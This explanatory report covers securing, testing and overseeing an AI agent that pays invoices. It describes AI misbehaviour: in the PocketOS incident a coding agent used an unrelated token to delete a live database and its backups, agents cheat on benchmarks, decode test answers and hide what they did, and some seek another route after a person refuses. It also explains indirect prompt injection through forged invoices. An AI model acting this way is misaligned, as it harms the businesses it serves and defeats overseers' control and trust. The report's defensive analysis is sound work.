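In January 2026, NIST asked in the Federal Register (2026) for examples and practices for securing agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which followed on 5 February, proposes a project whose main idea is to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to tie an agent's action to a human approval, and how to limit the damage after an attack. They left out agents from untrusted outside sources, so even if the project succeeds, it would not help the invoice company with a supplier's billing agent.

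The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST also started a wider programme that month, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which includes research on how agents authenticate themselves.

The publications since then are mostly groundwork. The August post on existing login practice began a series, which Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* continued in October. On 15 September, NIST (2026) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. NIST has also released a summary of the comments on the concept paper. But the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI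 Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the project's status as "soliciting comments" and lists no finished practice guide.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In May it expected to publish a draft for agents in late summer or early autumn and to finish by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent versions as proposals, with no draft of either. The title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so anyone searching NIST's site now needs both sets of terms.

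The invoice company has to act before NIST finishes a standard for agents, but it can already use the token guidelines and OAuth, which apply to much of the payment process described above.

### Five groups of risk

The six-agency guidance is broader than NIST's identity work. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May on behalf of two agencies from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups. The invoice examples in the table are invented.

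| Group | What goes wrong | Example at the invoice company | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a PDF add-on and can send payments through it | Own identity, minimum access, credentials that expire |
| Design and configuration | The organisation builds in a weakness before launch | The bank connection accepts an old approval after the amount has changed | A check at every request, barriers between systems |
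| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker steers it | To avoid overdue bills, the agent pays before the goods arrive | Explicit prohibitions, adversarial tests, human approval of high-impact actions |
| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an order number and another accepts it | Isolation, a list of approved tools, checks on each output |
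| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | A wrong payment passes through three agents with separate logs | Joined-up logs, a named owner of the risk |

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Giving an agent its own identity therefore isn't enough if that identity has too much access.

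The agencies want organisations to introduce agents gradually, widen their access only as evidence accumulates, and require human approval before an agent deletes critical records. They also recommend STPA, the hazard analysis from the previous section, for finding security problems as well as accidents. They support these recommendations with scenarios rather than measurements, so a company can't tell from the guidance which defence would save it the most money.

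The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying out €493,000 a day is probably not such a task, even with a cap on each payment. The company could comply by having the agent draft payments for a clerk to release. The agencies also advise considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, so ordinary software could pay the invoices that match an order exactly, and the agent could prepare the rest for a clerk. If the company lets the agent pay anyway, it should record why it departed from the guidance.

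For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies also suggest approval by several agents. This deserves some caution, because agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake. A second check is more useful when it uses different information, such as the warehouse's delivery record.

### Prompt injection

A forged invoice can contain text written to look like an instruction to the AI agent reading it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the text reaches the agent through material it reads in the course of its work. NIST calls such attacks "agent hijacking" when they cause an agent to take harmful actions.

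The attack works because a language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but the model still has to interpret all the text, and it sometimes gets the priority wrong. Agent developers therefore lack the dependable defence that database programmers have against SQL injection, a similar attack, which is to keep commands and data in separate channels.

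The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filtering out suspicious text but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks. Attackers can phrase the same instruction in endless ways, so they can reword it once a filter blocks it. Invoices are especially hard to filter because honest ones are full of instructions, such as "pay within 14 days" or "note our new bank account". A filter strict enough to remove every instruction would also remove content the agent needs.

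An attacker who keeps trying will probably get past even a very good filter. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure would have a higher chance.

The company should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do. Restricting the agent's access prevents much of that damage. A hijacked agent still can't edit the supplier file, and it can't pay a stranger if the bank connection only accepts accounts on file. The program that opens invoices should also be isolated from the internet, the bank login and the logs, so that it has no direct way to send confidential prices to an outsider.

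The company can go further and separate duties by splitting the agent into a reader, which sees the invoice, and a payer, which never does. The reader fills in a form with the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount, due date and account number. Ordinary software checks the form against the order and the delivery record before the payer uses it. Each field must accept only a number or a date, because a free-text field for "remarks" would pass the attacker's words to the payer.

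An attacker can still make the reader fill in the wrong numbers. If the forged invoice claims €9,900 and the order was for €350, the check fails and a clerk gets the invoice. If the numbers match an open order, the money goes to the real supplier's account. The remaining risk is mostly that a dishonest supplier overcharges on a genuine order, which companies faced long before they used agents.

### The PocketOS deletion

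In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, with no attacker involved. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in a post on X. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

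The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. With one request, the agent deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The newest separate copy that Crane could find was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

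When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its instructions. Such explanations are weak evidence, and Crane had an interest in blaming the suppliers. But the sequence of events, from the token to the request to the lost backups, explains the damage without any theory about the model's reasoning.

Several ordinary safeguards would have stopped that sequence. If the token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the request. If the agent had run in a sandbox that held only the staging files and credentials, it would not have found the token. An expiry time would also have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it. A few months after the incident, NIST staff warned that agents may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access.

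Railway could also have required a person to confirm the deletion through a channel the agent could not use, or held the data for a few days before erasing it. The company said afterwards that it had added such a delay to the request the agent used. A daily backup in another account that the agent could not access would have limited PocketOS's loss from the deletion to at most a day's data.

Crane's company could have set up the sandbox and the separate backup itself, but it could have limited a token's permissions only if its host offered that option. Before connecting an agent to an outside service, a deployer should therefore create a token for one harmless action and try to use it for something else on a test account.

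### The invoice agent's permissions

The table applies these defences to the invoice agent, split into a reader and a payer. Anything it does not list is forbidden.

| Resource | Reader | Payer | Who can change the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | Reads one new invoice at a time; cannot send or delete | No access | IT security |
| Orders and delivery records | No access | Reads the order named on the form | IT security |
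| Supplier file | No access | Reads it; cannot edit | IT security; two purchasing employees must agree on any change to the bank details themselves |
| Bank connection | No access | Schedules payments for the next morning to accounts on file, up to €10,000 each and €600,000 a day; above €2,000, only with a clerk's approval | Finance manager and IT security together |
| Bank's payment record | No access | Checks whether an invoice is already paid | IT security |
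| Sub-agents | Cannot create any | Starts a reader for one invoice, with access that expires after ten minutes | IT security |
| Internet and code execution | No access | No access | Requires a new review |
| Logs and backups | No access | No access | Requires a new review |
| Limits, permissions and pause switch | No access | No access | Requires a new review |

Software outside the agent has to enforce every row. For example, the mail server enforces the first, and the bank connection enforces the payment limits. The finance manager can't raise the payment limit alone, because then a fraudster who stole that one login could raise it too.

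Because of the split, the payer can't read a supplier's note explaining why an invoice differs from the order, so more invoices go to a clerk. If 5% of the 1,000 daily invoices carry such a note and each takes a clerk three minutes, that adds two and a half hours of work a day.

The permissions also don't prevent many of the agent's ordinary mistakes. The bank connection can refuse to pay the same invoice number twice, but if the reader misreads an order number and the misread number matches another open order for the same amount, the payment passes every limit in the table.

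## Testing reliability before and during deployment

Limiting an agent's permissions does not stop it from misreading an order number, so the company needs to know how often the agent makes such mistakes. The 0.5% error rate in the invoice example is an assumption. A real company would have to measure the rate and identify the kinds of error that make it up.

Suppose two agents each get 0.5% of invoices wrong. One fails on every credit note (a document that reduces an earlier bill) and handles everything else correctly. A company can eliminate these errors by sending credit notes to a clerk. The other agent fails at random, so the company can run each invoice through it twice and give a clerk the ones where the results differ. If the two runs err independently, both will be wrong on only 0.0025% of invoices. Running the first agent twice would not help, because it would repeat its mistakes.

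### What reliability consists of

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car making. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task. It is robust if it still works when a tool fails or a user rewords a request, and predictable if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. The fourth part, safety, is how much damage the agent does when it fails.

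The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds, five times each. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

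Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, even though the models became much more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of a request changed. The newest models broke the fewest rules. For every model, the most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to pay bills. The study covers only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so its methods are more likely than its scores to apply to a company's own agents.

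One of those methods separates two meanings of "predictable". If the invoice agent reports 99.5% confidence on every invoice and is right 99.5% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the errors. For that, the agent has to be less confident about the invoices it gets wrong, which the researchers call discrimination. A clerk who checks 50 of the day's 1,000 invoices at random will find one of the five errors about once every four days. If the agent can identify the 50 invoices most likely to be wrong, a clerk who checks those might find three or four errors every day. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on the general assistant tasks has not.

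Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that does something minor (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. They keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a disaster. A company should also set a separate limit on the worst outcomes.

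The table turns the four parts into tests for the invoice agent. The pass marks are invented.

| Part | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run 300 past invoices five times each | All five results agree on at least 285 invoices |
| Robustness | Run 1,000 past invoices with failing tools, another 1,000 with renamed data fields, and another 1,000 with reworded instructions | At most 10 errors in each 1,000 |
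| Predictability | Have the agent mark the 5% of invoices it is least sure about | The marked invoices contain at least 60% of all errors |
| Bounded damage | Run 200 forged, duplicate or altered invoices | The agent sends no payment outside its limits |

The company also needs a correct answer for each past invoice, but its payment records will contain some of its clerks' mistakes. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Without those tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration looked better. The company should therefore check the records wherever the agent and the clerk disagree before counting the difference as the agent's error.

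### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a job has twenty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, the agent completes about 82% of its jobs (0.99²⁰). If processing an invoice takes twenty such steps, the agent must get each step right about 99.975% of the time to process 99.5% of invoices correctly.

Small improvements in the accuracy of each step greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), an agent with step accuracy p has an even chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

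The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break both assumptions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on workflows of up to 20 linked parts. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the parts when it did them separately, which predicts about 35% success on the full chain, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, since an agent doing the full chain didn't have to pass every intermediate check. The rest probably comes from the agent's ability to carry on after a problem.

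Checking an agent's work partway through a job can also make it more likely to finish correctly. If ordinary software catches and repairs 90% of the errors at each step, step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the agent completes 98% of its twenty-step jobs instead of 82%.

But an early error can make later ones more likely, because the agent builds on its own wrong output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own errors and often did not recover from them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which. The simple formula is therefore a starting point for thinking about long tasks, and the company should measure success on whole invoices.

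A single cause can also produce errors in many invoices. An average of five wrong payments a day could mean five every day, or none for 19 days and then 100 in one day because a large supplier changed its invoice layout. Those 100 errors would cost about €49,000. A daily limit on payments is useful partly because it caps that loss.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the agent handles n test invoices without an error. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials to make that probability no more than 5%:

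(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Time at 1,000 invoices a day | Time at 20 large invoices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | Less than a day | 15 working days |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 3 working days | 150 working days |
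| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 30 working days | 6 years |

"95% confidence" means that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. This no longer holds if the company repeats the test until the agent passes. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The company should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt. To support the same claim, it needs about 4,700 trials if it allows one error and about 6,300 if it allows two.

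The last column of the table is a problem for the company because the payments that could cost it the most are also the rarest. Aviation has a much harder version of this problem. Rabanser and colleagues mention its target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so the evidence has to come mostly from the design. Similarly, the company can be confident that the agent won't pay €50,000 by mistake because the bank connection rejects anything above €10,000, and the company can test that limit directly.

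At an error rate of 0.5%, the invoice agent would make about 15 errors in 3,000 invoices, so it would fail a zero-error test. A count of 15 would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, so the company's estimate of €616,000 a year in wrong payments could be off by more than a third in either direction.

### When past tests stop being good evidence

The derivation assumes that each trial is independent and that future work resembles the test, and neither is quite true of invoices. If 3,000 test invoices come from 30 suppliers, with 100 from each, many of them test nearly the same thing. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 invoices count as about 275 independent ones, and a clean result rules out only error rates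 above about 1.1%. Testing a few invoices from each of many suppliers is better.

The mix of invoices also changes. Suppose the agent's error rate in the test was 0.1%, and next month 5% of invoices arrive in a new layout that it gets wrong one time in twenty. Its overall error rate rises to about 0.35%, although the agent has not changed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that deployment decisions can depend on which tasks the testers chose, how hard those tasks were and who judged the results.

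A new model version is a bigger change. Test results for the old version strictly apply only to that version, but they are still some evidence about the new one, since the two probably have a lot in common. Nobody can say how much without testing the new one.

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. In the main report of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test and may hide what it can do. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly €1,000 would be easy to recognise as a test. Mixing test cases into the normal flow of invoices makes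 them harder to spot.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also complete a task in a way its users would never accept. NIST describes reward hacking as a training problem in which a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, but the term now also covers cheating by trained agents. For example, if the bank connection refused a bill as a duplicate, the invoice agent might add a digit to the invoice number and resubmit it, which would clear the queue but make the company pay twice.

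The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

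| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so the results are a good reason to avoid some models for unsupervised work. Smaller differences are less certain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it may be close to the leaders or about level with Gemini 4 Neon.

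The company can't tell from the scores how often a model would cheat at paying invoices. A model that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, scores 0.8%. If the company's task resembles that scenario, the relevant figure is 20%. By the same calculation as before, with 25 trials, even a model that never cheated in any scenario could cheat at up to about 11% of kinds of task. Gray Swan repeats its scenarios, which gives a better estimate for each one but doesn't add new kinds of task.

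Other tests have produced very different rates. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported results for 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, the models cheated on 37.1% of the exercises they passed. Stern instructions with explicit consequences reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Models are probably more likely to cheat on hacking exercises than on invoices. Still, the company should plant known duplicates in its own tests and check what the agent sends to the bank connection.

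Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. If several invoice agents share a record of past cases, the company should remove any cheating from that record, because marking it as wrong may not be enough.

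### Releasing the invoice agent in stages

Tests on past invoices can't show how the agent will handle future ones, so the company should give it real work gradually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a closed trial to live use. Few official pass marks exist. According to MDDI, IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents when Singapore launched its framework for them. The conditions below are invented, but each is based on the agent's expected error rate of 0.5%.

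| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for advancing | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes past invoices on a copy of the system | Passes the tests of consistency, robustness and bounded damage | Does not apply |
| Shadow running, 20 working days | Processes all 1,000 live invoices a day but pays none; clerks pay them as before | At most 120 errors in 20,000 invoices; passes the predictability test | Any attempt to get round a check: back to replay |
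| Limited payments, 30 working days | Pays 100 small invoices a day, up to €50,000 in total | At most 20 errors in 3,000 payments; at least 70% of the misdirected money comes back within four weeks | Four errors in a day or eight in a week: back to shadow running. Any attempt to get round a check: back to replay |
| All small payments, 30 working days | Pays about 980 small invoices a day, up to €450,000 in total | At most 20 errors in a random sample of 3,000 payments | The same error counts in the sample: back to limited payments. Any attempt to get round a check: back to replay |
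| Full limits | Also proposes large payments for a clerk to approve | Does not apply | The same error counts in the sample: back to limited payments. Any attempt to get round a check: back to replay |

Shadow running is cheap and safe, and produces a lot of evidence. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would make about 100 errors in 20,000 invoices and would almost always pass. One with a rate of 0.75% would make about 150 and almost always fail. Clerks only need to check invoices where their own payment differs from the agent's. This misses cases where both make the same mistake, so the company should also compare a sample of invoices with suppliers' account statements.

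Shadow running can't measure how much money the company recovers from wrong payments, and the agent's value depends heavily on that. With €300,000 of savings and €616,000 of wrong payments a year, the company breaks even if it recovers about 51% of the wrongly paid money. In the limited stage, a clerk checks all 100 payments after they have left. The company can expect about 15 wrong payments worth €5,250 in total, which is a reasonable amount to risk to estimate the recovery rate. Fifteen cases give only a rough estimate, so the required recovery rate is 70% rather than 51%.

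The limit of 20 errors is a compromise between rejecting good agents and accepting bad ones. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would pass about nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 1% about one time in thirty.

Once the agent pays all the small invoices, a clerk checks 100 random payments a day, which takes five hours at three minutes each. The company should continue these checks after the last stage, because the agent's error rate can rise as suppliers and software change. With these numbers, an agent whose error rate had not risen would be sent back by chance less than once a year. If the error rate tripled, the company would usually notice within two weeks. A smaller sample would save time but take longer to reveal a problem.

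Large payments still require a clerk's approval however well the agent performs, because even 150 working days without an error on large invoices would only rule out an error rate above 0.1%. A separate test is needed to check whether the clerks notice a wrong proposal.

The whole process takes at least 80 working days, and the provider may release a new model before it ends. Repeating the process for each new model would be safer but could leave the agent permanently on trial. The company should instead keep the old version running, if its contract allows, while the new one processes 5,000 past invoices and then 5,000 live ones in shadow. If the new version makes at most 60 errors in those 10,000 invoices and never tries to bypass a check, it spends five working days at the limited stage before taking over. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% passes this test about nine times in ten, and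 one with 0.75% about one time in twenty. If the provider withdraws the old version without warning, the agent goes back to drafting payments until the new version has passed.

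## Placing human decisions and keeping the people who make them effective

Under the release plan, a clerk approves every large payment. This protects the company only if the clerk notices when a payment is wrong, and in experiments in 2026, people who approved agents' requests often missed the dangerous ones. The company has to work out which of the agent's actions a person should review and how to keep that person attentive.

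### Where a person can step in

The table compares five arrangements. A company can combine them, and most will need to.

| Arrangement | In the invoice example | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A clerk releases each of the 1,000 payments | Any wrong payment the clerk notices | The clerk stops reading, and the agent waits |
| Approval at checkpoints | A clerk approves payments above €2,000 | The most expensive single errors | Nobody looks at smaller errors beforehand |
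| Live monitoring | A clerk watches payments go through and can pause the agent | The rest of a run of errors, after the first few | Attention drifts when nothing happens |
| Batch review | A clerk checks the day's list before the payments leave the next morning | Duplicates and other errors that show up across several payments | Useless if the actions are already irreversible |
| Review by another AI system | A second model compares each payment with the order | Errors at any volume | It may make the same mistakes as the agent |

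Requiring the clerk to approve every action may give less control than it seems to, because the clerk may have little information to judge by. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to pay a known supplier €7,500 looks normal unless the clerk knows that the agent paid for the same order yesterday under another invoice number. Requests from coding agents often show even less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

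Approving every action also removes much of the reason for having an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse, because some harm becomes visible only after many small actions add up. They want people to do more of the work beforehand by writing rules that include when the agent must hand a decision to a person.

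A checkpoint is one such condition. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in May that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, although its framework is voluntary. The person at a checkpoint can also change an action, not just approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "return of control", a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change the details or add information before the agent continues. With a similar feature, the clerk could correct the amount of a payment instead of rejecting the payment.

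Companies can also reduce the number of approval requests by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox. Sandboxing cut permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It only works if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly, and it doesn't help with payments, which have to take effect outside the sandbox.

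Experienced users of coding agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent live. Live monitoring doesn't suit invoice payments, because the invoice agent can schedule hundreds of them while a clerk reads the first few. The overnight delay lets the clerk review the payments as a batch instead.

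An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but somebody still has to check its work. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Few studies compare these arrangements directly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another had an AI reviewer, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

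The group with standing rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, about 40%. This was roughly 20 percentage points lower than the group that reviewed every action and 14 or 15 points lower than the AI reviewer. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision, and then approved the actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

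The first of those differences could be anywhere from 8 to 32 points, and the arrangements differed in several ways. Eighteen actions are also too few to tire anyone, which biases the comparison in favour of approving each action. Still, the experiment is a good reason for the company to use firm prohibitions where it can, such as the bank connection's refusal to pay unknown accounts, which doesn't depend on a tired clerk's judgement.

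### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate information, enough time, the competence to judge and a motive to intervene, and without these mostly serves to take the blame for what the system does.

The clerk controls a payment if the bank connection cannot send it without the clerk's approval. A rejection also has to block later attempts to make the same payment. If the clerk rejects a €3,800 payment, for example, the agent must not be able to send two of €1,900 instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that coding agents look for another route when a user refuses a request.

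The clerk's screen should show the invoice, the order, the delivery record and recent payments to the same supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user can undo the action. But it found that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. A clerk given the agent's complete log, for example, would probably read none of it.

The practitioners in that study admitted skipping reviews when they were short of time. At six minutes each, 20 large invoices take two hours to review, so the manager has to keep two hours free, including at the end of the month. The clerk must also know the work well enough to recognise an unusual order, which takes experience with real invoices.

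Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on earlier research to argue that overseers must want to do the job well and work in a place that rewards them for it. If a manager judges a clerk who reviews payments by how many bills are paid on time, every rejection counts against the clerk.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a term used in the debate on autonomous weapons. Baum and colleagues apply these conditions to agents.

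The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. In the payment example, the company's reason for paying is that the goods arrived in order. If the warehouse rejects a delivery and the agent holds the payment, it tracks that reason. If it pays anyway, it doesn't, even if a clerk clicked "approve".

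The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. The head of accounts payable might meet this condition after watching the trials and reading the results, but a temporary clerk who has never seen the agent fail probably wouldn't.

An agent can respond well to immediate reasons and badly to more distant ones. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes and gives way correctly but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The invoice agent might likewise pay every bill correctly but three weeks early. A clerk who checks payments one at a time would not notice that this conflicts with the finance manager's wish to keep the cash until the end of the month.

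This is a good argument against equating control with the number of approvals. An agent that follows the finance manager's written rules may be under more meaningful control than one whose requests a clerk approves without careful review. But the original account leaves open whose reasons should count. Somebody has to decide, for example, between suppliers who want their money early and a finance manager who wants to pay late.

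Relying on rules creates its own problems. A manager can ask an employee whether they understand why a rule matters and correct a misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues warn that talking to an agent doesn't give the same assurance, so the company has to spell out its reasons and then inspect the results. The company may choose the wrong rule or implement it badly in software. The agent may break the rule, and whoever inspects the records may miss it.

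### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act turns several of an overseer's needs into legal requirements, but only for high-risk systems. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the overseers, where appropriate, to:

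- understand what it can and can't do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for police, border, migration and asylum work where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

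Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that the Act makes providers design oversight measures that deployers need not implement. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up a complex oversight arrangement. The separate duty to monitor the system requires little more than watching it and suspending its use when a risk appears. Model developers also don't have to tell providers enough about the underlying model for them to design good oversight.

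The gap may be narrower than that. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists duties that apply directly to deployers, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring deployers to implement those measures in some form. But the wording is indirect, and a deployer that assigned one trained clerk to approve 1,000 payments a day could argue that it had complied.

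None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Article 14 will probably never bind the invoice company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveys common agents and lists a finance agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. The company can still use Article 14 as a checklist, though being aware of automation bias doesn't make anyone immune to it.

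### How often people catch mistakes

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. When the machine fails, the operator has to step in with skills that have faded. Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it predates language models, but it describes the invoice clerk's position well.

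Researchers have since studied how people use automated advice in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in 2010 and attributed overreliance to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling the clerk to be careful won't help much while other work competes for the clerk's attention.

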